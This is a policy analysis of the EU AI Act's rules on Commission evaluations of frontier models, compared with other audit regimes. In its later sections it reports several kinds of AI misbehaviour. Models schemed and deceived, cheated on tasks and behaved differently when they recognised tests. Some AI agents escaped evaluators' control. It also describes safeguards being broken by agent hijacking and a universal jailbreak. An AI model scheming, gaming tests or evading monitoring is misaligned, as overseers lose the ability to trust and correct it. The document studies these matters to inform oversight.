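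| Logging | Commission may have it disabled and removed, to the extent necessary | Delete this power | Commission may have it disabled, to the extent necessary |
| Objections to an expert | No formal procedure | A formal right to object | Provider may submit reasoned observations |
| One expert for rival companies | Allowed | Prevent it | Allowed, but the Commission considers the expert's contracts with other providers |
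| Scientific panel members as experts | Direct appointment | Open procurement; experts independent of the Commission | Direct appointment |
| Interim measures | Allowed | Delete them, or add a right to be heard and a stricter test of urgency | Allowed |
| Time to reply to preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases | At least 21 days |
| Length of reply | 50 pages | Waiver for complex cases | 50 pages |
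| Method of sharing real-time data | Commission decides | Consult the provider | Commission decides, but may invite proposals |
| Reopening a closed case | "At any time" | Only on significant new evidence | "At any time" deleted; grounds still open-ended |

Industry got a requirement that access be "appropriate" to its purpose, though this is a weaker limit than "necessary and proportionate". The difference may be small in practice, because the Commission must always act proportionately. But the Commission also widened the range of access. The draft mentioned all levels of access that employees have, whereas under the final text access "may include but is not limited to" those levels. Providers must also remove any constraints that would materially impede an evaluation.

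The Commission's draft allowed two weeks to reply. CCIA Europe wanted four, the minimum in EU competition cases, and the Commission settled on three. That is short for a dispute about how a model works, though the Commission can set a longer period or extend it on request. The 50-page limit is less of a hardship, because 50 pages can hold 235,000 characters and annexes of supporting evidence do not count. BSA also asked for an oral hearing and an independent hearing officer, and got neither.

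CCIA Europe also worried about how the Commission would protect trade secrets in its files. A company that the Commission accuses has a right to see the evidence, which may include its competitors' documents. The final rules let only the company's outside lawyers, economists and technical experts see unredacted documents, and the Commission can withhold those documents in exceptional circumstances.

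If the Commission thinks a document is not confidential, the company that supplied it has one week to object. That is little time for a company with hundreds of documents in dispute, and the Commission did not extend it. But if the company does object, the Commission must issue a reasoned decision and wait at least another week before disclosing anything, which gives the company time to ask a court to intervene.

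### Whether the company may keep its logs

The words "to the extent necessary" in the logging rule were already in the March draft, so they were not a concession to industry. PPC Land quoted them from that draft, and Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reported the same limit. The only visible change is from "disable and remove" to "disable", so a provider must switch off its logging but need not remove it.

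The Commission has a good reason to want this power. A developer that could read the prompts would know which risk the Commission was investigating. It could then train the model to refuse those prompts, or send them to a more cautious version, making the model seem safer than it is. Uuk called the power proportionate because it reduces the risk of such manipulation.

CCIA Europe replied that companies use logs to detect intruders, and that Article 55 of the Act itself requires adequate cybersecurity for these models. Switching logs off could also breach data protection or financial rules. BSA added that without logs, a company could not verify that the Commission's experts had used source code or weights only for the evaluation.

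The Actuarial Association of Europe pointed out that without the audit trail inspectors normally keep, the Commission may struggle to prove what its evaluators did if a company challenges a later penalty. The Commission could keep its own logs, but a company accused on the basis of those logs would have to trust the Commission to have kept them accurately.

A company can watch for theft of a model's weights without recording what evaluators ask, by measuring only how much data leaves its server. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fill 2 terabytes. An evaluator who collects 100,000 answers of 5,000 characters each takes about half a gigabyte, so copying the weights would move 4,000 times as much data. This measurement would be less useful for detecting theft of source code, which takes up little space, or of weights copied slowly over many months.

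The limit in the final text arguably requires the Commission to leave such a meter on, since turning it off would not help keep the questions secret. But a company would have to make that argument in each case. The Commission did not adopt BSA's proposal that both sides agree on a logging protocol in advance. That would have been a better solution, because it would have protected the questions and left a record of access.

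### Who may act as the Commission's expert

CCIA Europe objected that the draft let one expert evaluate competing providers, since the expert could accidentally reveal one company's methods to another. Even an unusually well-informed question might reveal them. CCIA Europe also argued that giving companies the same advice could leave several of them with the same security weakness.

Few organisations can evaluate AI models, so banning them from working for rival companies could leave some companies without an evaluator. If only five organisations could test for biological risk and ten companies had models to test, half of the companies would have no evaluator. Accounting firms manage the same conflict by assigning separate teams to rival clients, and four firms audit most of the world's largest listed companies. An expert who has seen several models can also better judge whether one of them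 is unusually dangerous.

Providers gained a way to object to an individual expert. If a provider's observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert fails the Act's criteria, the Commission "may" dismiss the expert but does not have to. The final text's clause on dismissal refers, apparently by mistake, to observations made under paragraph 4, although providers make them under paragraph 5.

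CCIA Europe argued that the Act does not give the scientific panel, which advises the AI Office, the task of evaluating models. This argument is weak because Article 92(2) expressly allows the Commission to choose experts from the panel to carry out evaluations. The association's concern about impartiality is stronger. The panel can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, and a member who had helped to raise the alarm would have a reason to find the danger. The panel has 60 members, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, so the Commission should be able to find one who had no part in the alert, though not always one with the right expertise.

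Uuk worried more about experts who are too close to industry. He noted that the European Medicines Agency bars experts who worked for drug companies in the previous three years. Because AI evaluators are scarce, he proposed letting people move straight from AI companies into evaluation until August 2028, with stricter rules after that.

He also wanted experts to declare their interests publicly and to wait 12 months before working for an AI provider. The European Commission now requires a declaration of interests but has not imposed a waiting period. An expert could therefore evaluate a company's model and join the company a week later, bringing what they had learned about its rivals.

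### Interim measures

Under Article 5(3) of the final regulation, the Commission can order urgent measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only an initial finding that the provider has broken the Act, together with a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest.

CCIA Europe argued that this exceeds the Act, which it reads as allowing such measures only against AI systems (the products built on models). It added that suspending a model could disable many products that depend on it and might be technically impossible if people had already downloaded the model.

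The legal argument is serious. Article 93 of the Act already lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The regulation adds a power to order that a model be kept off the market before proceedings have begun. The Commission based the regulation on two provisions of the Act that let it write detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards, and a power to block a product seems to go beyond that. The regulation's introduction refers only to the possibility to "request measures" at this stage.

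The association's complaint that providers would have no right to be heard was weaker. Article 94 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, already gives providers of general-purpose models the procedural rights in the EU's market surveillance rules, including the right to be heard unless the matter is too urgent.

Uuk defended interim measures, arguing that failures in one model can spread quickly to the companies and people who use it, and that a product safety regime is not credible without such measures. He asked the Commission to confirm that the measures also apply to models already on sale and remain available after proceedings begin. He explained why a regulator would want this power, but did not show that the Act gives it to the Commission.

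No court has decided whether outside access endangers trade secrets or security. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, and they covered independent external evaluations among other subjects, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In November, Commissioner Virkkunen told reporters that the Act requires the use of external experts to test a very capable model, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Article 55 does not contain that requirement.

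Formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could begin in December 2026 or January 2027, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, citing Bloomberg. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had so far sent only requests for information.

### How an evaluator could leak a secret

Neither CCIA Europe nor BSA cited a case of an evaluator leaking a developer's secrets. This is only mildly reassuring, because evaluators have seldom had access to anything as valuable as model weights.

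BSA cited a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND that catalogued 38 ways to attack the security of model weights. The report recommended, among other measures, reducing the number of people who can access the weights, and every outside evaluator with a copy adds to that number. A small nonprofit is also unlikely to defend itself against foreign intelligence services as well as a large developer can, so spies may prefer to target the nonprofit. Some evaluators have had trouble controlling the models they test. Virkkunen listed independent evaluation organisations among those whose AI agents had escaped control, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

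In December 2020 hackers broke into the European Medicines Agency, the EU's drug regulator, and took documents about the Pfizer and BioNTech vaccine, some of which later appeared online. The EU continued to require drug companies to submit their data. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because someone who steals a model's weights has the product itself, while a leaked vaccine file is not enough to make the vaccine.

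The final regulation meets several of the industry's requests on security. The Commission must assess an expert's security arrangements before appointing them, and can dismiss an expert who fails to protect secrets. The regulation also applies Article 78(2) of the Act to experts by cross-reference. That article requires adequate cybersecurity and the deletion of data once it is no longer needed, so CCIA Europe got the deletion rule it had asked for. These duties help protect against careless or dishonest experts, but a promise of confidentiality does not prevent hacking.

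Developers can reduce the risk much further by controlling the form of access. If the weights stay on a company's servers, an evaluator has no copy to lose. The company can also restrict an account to named people, limit the number of queries and close the account after the test. The British defence and security think tank RUSI (2026) drew up a matrix of access types and their risks with help from 39 experts, some from AI companies. The risk varies so much with the type of access that it is a poor reason to refuse outside evaluation altogether, though it is a reason to choose the type carefully.

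### Keeping the questions from the developer

Testing on the company's own servers lets the company see the evaluator's questions. If the questions end up in the training data, the next model may score better without being safer. The company could also train a model to refuse those exact questions but not similar ones. Some questions are dangerous in themselves. For example, a good test of whether a model can help make a nerve agent may contain information that the evaluator does not want to send to anyone.

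Companies want to protect their models and evaluators their questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argued that existing methods protect both sides' privacy inadequately, especially the evaluator's. Until recently, either the evaluator had to risk sending its questions to the company, or the company had to risk sending its model to the evaluator.

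Google DeepMind (2026) described a pilot in August that avoided this choice by using a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose encrypted contents even the computer's operator cannot read. In such a test, the hardware first produces a signed statement of which program is running inside. Each side checks this statement before releasing the key to its own material. The enclave then decrypts the model and the questions, runs the test and releases only the results both sides have agreed to share.

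AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute evaluated Google's Gemini model in the pilot. Neither could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see their prompts or the model's responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. OpenMined, which made the software used in the pilot, is also working with the US standards agency NIST on evaluations that protect both sides' data.

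Such an enclave would give both sides much of what they want in the Commission's evaluations. The developer would keep custody of its weights, as BSA asked, and the Commission would have less need to disable logging because the developer's logs could not capture the questions. The final regulation lets the Commission specify the technical means of access, so it could choose an enclave without changing the rules.

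In 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secret keys from enclaves on Intel and AMD processors if the attacker has physical access to the machine. Google supplied both the model and the cloud service in the pilot, so the evaluators still had to trust the company not to tamper with its hardware. A computer run by an independent organisation would protect the evaluators' questions better, but the developer would have to trust that organisation with its encrypted weights.

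Testing a model in an enclave also does not by itself prove that it is the model customers use. The evaluator can confirm that the model file did not change during the test, but someone still has to compare it with the model on the company's live servers. The Commission would need access to the company's infrastructure to make that comparison, and it can request this access under the final regulation.

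## What outside evaluations and audits have added in practice

A requirement that achieves little is disproportionate even if it is cheap to comply with. Almost all the evidence on what outsiders add to the testing of frontier models comes from evaluations that developers chose to allow. Those evaluations support a requirement to the extent that outsiders found something the developer had missed or left out of its own account.

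### Safeguards that outsiders broke

The most concrete results come from attacks on safeguards. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, which plants new instructions in text the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time and let an attacker control the systems the agent could reach in that session. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

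The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) began attacking OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May 2025, before the release of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave AISI versions of its models that do not refuse requests and let it read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations. AISI reported more than a dozen vulnerabilities, and OpenAI responded with engineering changes and new training for its filters. Anthropic reported that AISI and its US counterpart had found a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting past a model's safeguards, and that it had restructured those safeguards instead of patching them.

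Both companies were describing partnerships they wanted to present well, but a developer gains little by making up flaws in its own product. These cases are therefore good evidence that outsiders find real flaws and that developers fix them.

The AI Security Institute has studied more than 30 advanced systems over two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its testers found a way past the safeguards of every system they attacked, but the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. Outside testing may have contributed to that improvement, but developers were also strengthening their safeguards for their own reasons, so the figures do not measure how much the testing helped.

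Sometimes an outside evaluator only confirms what the developer already knows. In May 2025, Apollo Research, a British evaluation organisation, advised Anthropic against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic wrote that its own staff had seen much the same behaviour and had reduced it before release. The warning still had some value because it gave the public a second opinion on a serious problem, but Anthropic would probably have fixed the model without it.

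### Errors and disagreements in Anthropic's risk reports

METR, the evaluation nonprofit, has also checked whether a developer's written case for safety is sound, starting with a pilot. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that led to a catastrophe. Anthropic released the report voluntarily, as practice for duties under its own safety policy. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company shared unredacted drafts, answered written questions and let METR interview staff. METR broadly agreed with the report's conclusion.

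Later reviews were more critical. In May 2026, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic's evidence included a staff survey in which, METR found, it had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the survey's sample was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about risk. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but accepted it because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

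One miscounted answer made the evidence look stronger than it was, and a reader of the public report could not have found the mistake. The error was small, and correcting it did not change the assessment of risk. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers the planned revision, still found the conclusion inadequately supported.

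The 186-page August 2026 report raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) responded for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

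They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they believed its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A requirement for outside review is meant to produce this kind of information, which the developer had and the public did not.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

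METR had much more access for its next assessment. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* reports that METR analysed internal data and interviewed employees over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It ruled out growth in training computation as the explanation and guessed that much of the increase came from using AI to do the research. METR's staff disagreed on some points, and progress on messier tasks may have been slower.

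METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Such a threshold has little value if the developer alone decides whether its models have crossed it, so a second opinion on that question is more useful than one on a general description of risk.

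However, the public cannot check METR's reasoning. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis, as well as new safety and security measures.

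A reviewer who works from the developer's report will also miss whatever the developer missed. The August report disclosed an eleven-month gap, which Anthropic had not noticed earlier, in the classifiers that screen for chemical and biological misuse. Someone who tested the classifiers or had access to the company's systems might have found it much sooner.

### How much time and access evaluators get

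In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared the external testing that eight developers had arranged for a recent model, using published documents and the companies' survey answers. The table also includes a figure for Anthropic from *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

| Developer and model | Outside testers | Longest access before release | Deepest access reported | Publication of findings |
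|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AISI and Apollo Research | Under a week | Pre-release versions | By testers, after company review |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine named organisations | Two to three weeks | Version trained without refusals | Pre-release results need approval |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unnamed | Three to five weeks | Safety filters off | Google staff write the reports |
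| xAI, Grok 4 | Unnamed | Over five weeks | Version trained without refusals | By testers, after company review |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | An institute under a Chinese ministry | Not given | Version trained without refusals | Free after release |
| Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba | None mentioned | – | – | – |

Of these developers, only xAI clearly allowed the four weeks that the Code suggests for most evaluations. That figure comes from xAI's own survey answer, and nobody can confirm it with the testers because xAI did not name them. Short tests make both false positives and false negatives more likely. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators with more time can design tests for the specific model, correct faults in their methods and repeat surprising results.

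OpenAI's outside testers finished after the company had deployed GPT-5 widely among its own staff. Testing at that stage can protect customers, but it comes too late to guard against what a model might do inside the company.

Access to a model does not guarantee a clear result. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, with access to a version without safeguards and to the model's unedited reasoning. It tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by exploiting flaws in a task instead of doing the work. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports an estimate of 11.3 hours if these attempts count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR does not consider its test reliable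 at the upper figure. The cheating was a useful finding, but a regulator could not have based a limit on these estimates.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same month. METR (2026) later wrote that, for misalignment risks, periodic assessments of a whole company looked much more promising than assessments of one model at its public release. If METR is right, Illinois's yearly timetable suits these risks better than the Code's focus on each new model, although an Illinois auditor need not assess the models at all. Testing before release still makes more sense for misuse by customers.

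### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

The developer usually chooses its evaluator and often controls what the evaluator can publish. METR could publish its post on GPT-5.6 Sol only after OpenAI had reviewed and approved it. Google DeepMind pays its outside testers, and its staff rate how serious the testers' findings are. Microsoft's red team was one of the nine organisations that tested GPT-5, and Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI.

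METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it access and free use of their models. In August 2026 it reported on its website that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it can afford to refuse fees. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, questions METR's independence because it grew out of an organisation led by Paul Christiano, a former colleague and housemate of Anthropic's chief executive. Such ties are a fair concern, but METR's reviews of Anthropic have become more critical over time.

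The terms for outside evaluators improved in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters story. Other evaluators have weaker rights. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

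OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November 2026. Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months. Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks, and its public results cannot cover models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI may remove confidential evidence from Apollo's reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

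The blogger thezvi welcomed the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argued that they fell well short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised in September. Three safety researchers recently fired by OpenAI agreed.

Supporters of mandatory evaluation sometimes underestimate the problem of companies paying their own evaluators. Soder and Oueslati cite the scandals at Enron, Wirecard and Boeing as evidence that companies should not check themselves, but Enron and Wirecard had outside auditors, Arthur Andersen and EY, which approved their accounts for years. Boeing is a better example of self-checking, because the US aviation regulator had delegated much of its safety checking to Boeing employees.

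In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants then polluted less.

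The experiment changed assignment, payment and checking together, so it is unclear which mattered most. It also relied on physical measurements that a second team could repeat, whereas two teams can disagree in good faith about the risk from an AI model. But it is strong evidence that an audit's value depends on who hires the auditor. Both the Code and the Illinois Act leave that choice to the developer.

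### Models that suspect a test

An evaluation is informative only if the model behaves in the test much as it would elsewhere. Recent models often recognise when they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, saw no extreme misbehaviour in early testing of Claude Opus 4.6, according to Anthropic's February 2026 system card, which describes tests of the model. But Apollo did not reach a conclusion about the model's alignment, because the model so often remarked that it might be in a test. Apollo did not think it could learn much without substantial further experiments. The next month, METR (2026) warned that the same problem might have weakened Anthropic's own assessment of the model.

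The problem of evaluation awareness seems to be growing. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than its predecessor, according to the company's system card, cited by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* described a comparison of models' behaviour in tests and in real use. Models that often reasoned about what was expected of them in a test were more likely to respect warnings in real use than in similar tests, so the tests made them look worse than they were. But models that scored better in the tests also tended to behave better in real use. An evaluator may therefore be able to rank models even if it can't predict how often each will misbehave.

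Evaluation awareness affects a developer's own tests as much as an outsider's, so it is no reason to prefer internal testing, but it reduces the benefit of any rule that depends on testing. Evaluators can partly avoid the problem by examining records of real use or the model's internal activity, but this requires deeper access than most of them get. A compliance audit largely avoids the problem because it checks whether a company followed its safety framework, which does not depend on how the model behaves in a test.

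Evaluations also have more ordinary weaknesses. *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, by Ryan, reports Anthropic's advice that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it" and that results can change with the order of the answers in a multiple-choice question.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks people applying for jobs or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and racial group, or gives them high scores, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

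For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and they found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. An employer that published nothing may be breaking the law, but it may also not use an automated hiring tool, or may have decided that its tool is exempt. New York City's rules cover a tool only if its output replaces human judgement or outweighs every other factor, and each employer decides whether its own use meets that test.

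Enforcement was weak as well. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city agency had received only two complaints in about two years. The agency had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

The audits are narrow and do not examine bias against older or disabled applicants. An employer may keep using a tool that gets a poor result, but doing so risks a discrimination claim. Lara Groves, Jacob Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024) and concluded that the law had not created an effective auditing regime. The law did not make clear who counted as an independent auditor, and auditors had trouble getting the data they needed.

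Employers and software vendors negotiate audit prices privately, so the cost is uncertain. Several employers can sometimes rely on one audit of a vendor's tool, which lowers the cost for each. The penalty is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, but an employer that expects no inspection has little reason to worry about the fines.

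Local Law 144 resembles frontier model evaluation only loosely. Its auditors do a simple calculation on hiring records, while an evaluator of a frontier model looks for abilities that may be previously unknown. The city also has to supervise thousands of employers, and it cannot tell which of them use these tools in many cases. Illinois has perhaps a dozen developers to watch, all of them well known, and its largest penalty is 2,000 times the city's. Illinois is therefore unlikely to see the widespread evasion that New York has. Its audits could still be as narrow as New York's, because an Illinois developer writes the framework that its auditor checks, much as New York employers decide whether the law covers them.

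### Yearly audits of very large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act is a closer comparison. It requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks compliance with the Act's duties, such as handling complaints and assessing risks to elections or children, and reaches a conclusion on each: positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the overall opinion is not positive, the platform has one month to adopt a report explaining how it will fix the problems or why it will not follow a recommendation. It must publish that report within three months of receiving the audit.

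An auditor must not have sold the platform other services on the same subjects in the previous 12 months. It must not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee must not depend on the result.

The first audit reports appeared in late 2024. Unlike New York's employers, the platforms generally complied with the audit requirement. The platforms are few, the European Commission names each one publicly, and fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. Large accounting firms did most of the audits, including EY for Google and Meta and KPMG for TikTok. Auditors issued negative conclusions on individual duties, and platforms published plans to correct the problems. So companies can find auditors for a new and complicated law within about two years, and those auditors will sometimes criticise a powerful client.

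Auditors could check whether a platform had a procedure for assessing risks more easily than whether the assessment was good. Many terms in the Act, such as "timely" and "reasonable", are undefined, and auditors often measured a platform against its own definitions. Some auditors also declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating.

The audits have not replaced the regulator's own investigations. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million over its paid blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. It had announced preliminary findings on all three in July 2024, months before the first audit reports were published, so X's audit played no part in discovering those problems.

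In 2020, before the detailed audit rules were written, the Commission estimated that an audit would cost a platform roughly €55,000 to €545,000 a year. The largest platforms probably pay more. Even several times the upper figure would be small for a company like Google, but the cost matters more to the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that operates Wikipedia, which must also be audited.

The Illinois audit closely resembles this regime. In both, a few large companies hire their own auditors each year to check their compliance with broad duties whose details the companies partly define themselves. Most developers in Illinois will probably have the required audits, and the audits will probably be better at checking procedures than at judging risk. AISI's attacks on safeguards are a better guide to external evaluation under the Code than the platform audits are, because evaluators under the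 Code run experiments on a model.

### What a legal duty would change

The record of voluntary testing could overstate or understate what mandatory evaluation would add. The developers that invited outside testing were the most willing to hear criticism, and they worked with some of the most capable evaluators. A reluctant developer that hires the cheapest qualified firm will probably get less useful results. But the most serious undisclosed problems may be at companies that have never invited outside testing, and mandatory evaluation could uncover them.

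Three of the eight developers in the Future of Life Institute's comparison mentioned no outside testing. Current rules only partly close that gap. Meta took part in METR's exercise in early 2026, but it refused to sign the Code, so Appendix 3.5 does not require it to have its models tested. The Illinois Act will require yearly audits, but not tests, of any developer above its thresholds.

A duty would also make outside checks harder to abandon. A developer can let a voluntary arrangement lapse after an embarrassing report. OpenAI's agreements are short pilots, and OpenAI acknowledges that the first phase of METR's work is narrower than METR had proposed. A signatory to the Code cannot drop external evaluation without a valid exemption.

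Audits under the Illinois Act would mainly check whether a company follows its own safety practices and commitments, which most voluntary evaluations leave out. In thezvi's view, none of OpenAI's four pilots checks this. Such a check requires access to records more than new science, so it is the easiest part of outside checking to make compulsory now.

Outside auditing will be worth less if the commitments are vague. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of verifying and auditing is premature, because companies do not make standardised claims about loss of control that outsiders could confirm or refute. There are also no settled methods for measuring that risk. Cotra considers auditing valuable, but wants developers to publish their evidence so that other researchers can work out what the standards should be.

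Neither mandate guarantees that kind of openness. Illinois will receive only the redacted audit report, so an auditor could reach a worrying conclusion from evidence that neither the public nor the Attorney General sees in the report. The public was in that position with METR's November assessment. In Europe, the Commission can at least use its own powers to request the missing evidence.

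## Costs, less burdensome alternatives and the test of proportionality

When CCIA Europe called the Code's safety measures disproportionate, it used a word with a settled meaning in EU law. A proportionate measure passes three steps:

1. It is suitable, meaning that it helps to achieve a legitimate aim.
2. It is necessary, meaning that no less burdensome measure would achieve the aim equally well.
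3. It is not excessive, meaning that its disadvantages are not out of proportion to the aim.

External evaluation should pass the first step, because outsiders have found flaws in models' safeguards that developers then fixed. The second step depends on the alternatives industry prefers, and the third on what evaluation costs and how much harm it prevents.

### How strictly courts apply the test

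The EU's Court of Justice set out these steps in *Fedesa* (1990), in which veterinary drug companies challenged a ban on giving certain hormones to livestock. The Court upheld the ban and accepted that the ban's aim could justify substantial losses for some traders. Where legislators have to make political and economic choices, the Court strikes down a measure only if it is "manifestly inappropriate" to its aim, a test that few economic rules fail.

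A company's challenge is more likely to succeed if the legislators ignored an important cost. In *Spain v Council* (2006), the Court annulled a subsidy scheme for cotton because the Council, which represents the member states, could not show that it had considered all the labour costs of growing the crop. The Commission's impact assessment for the AI Act dates from 2021, before legislators added duties for general-purpose models, so it does not cover the cost of evaluating them. That omission probably would not invalidate Article 55, because in *Czech Republic v Parliament and Council* (2019), a case about firearms, the Court held that legislators can do without a formal impact assessment if they have enough information from other sources.

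The Code is hard to challenge in court because companies choose whether to sign it. A company is more likely to raise proportionality when it appeals against a fine for evaluating a model inadequately under Article 55. The Commission would then have to defend what it demanded of that company, and the Court could cancel or reduce the fine.

US federal agencies compare costs with benefits. Under a 1993 executive order, an agency should regulate only if the benefits justify the costs, and should normally choose the option with the greatest net benefit. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled against the Environmental Protection Agency because it had refused to consider cost when it decided to regulate power plants' mercury emissions.

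The two methods can lead to different choices. Suppose a basic audit costs $2 million and prevents $5 million of expected harm, while a thorough one costs $4 million and prevents $9 million. A US agency would choose the thorough audit because its net benefit is $5 million rather than $3 million. An EU court would first ask how much protection the legislators wanted. If the basic audit provides that much, the thorough one is unnecessary despite its larger net benefit. Otherwise, the basic audit is not a real alternative.

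The Illinois legislature does not have to use either method. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Supreme Court held that an economic law may rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence". A court would not strike down the audit requirement merely because its costs exceed its benefits, so NetChoice had to persuade legislators and the governor on cost.

### What an outside check costs

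The European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2025* (2025) separates direct costs, such as compliance expenses, from indirect ones, such as reduced investment or competition. It counts only the costs a rule adds to what companies would have spent anyway.

Objectors have offered few figures. NetChoice called the audit "potentially expensive", and the German industry federation BDI called the draft Code's burdens costly in *Risks to Europe’s Competitiveness within the General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, but neither gave an amount.

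The most useful fee estimates come from supporters of auditing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance and gives a rough price for each, "with very high uncertainty".

| Level of assurance | Estimated cost | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
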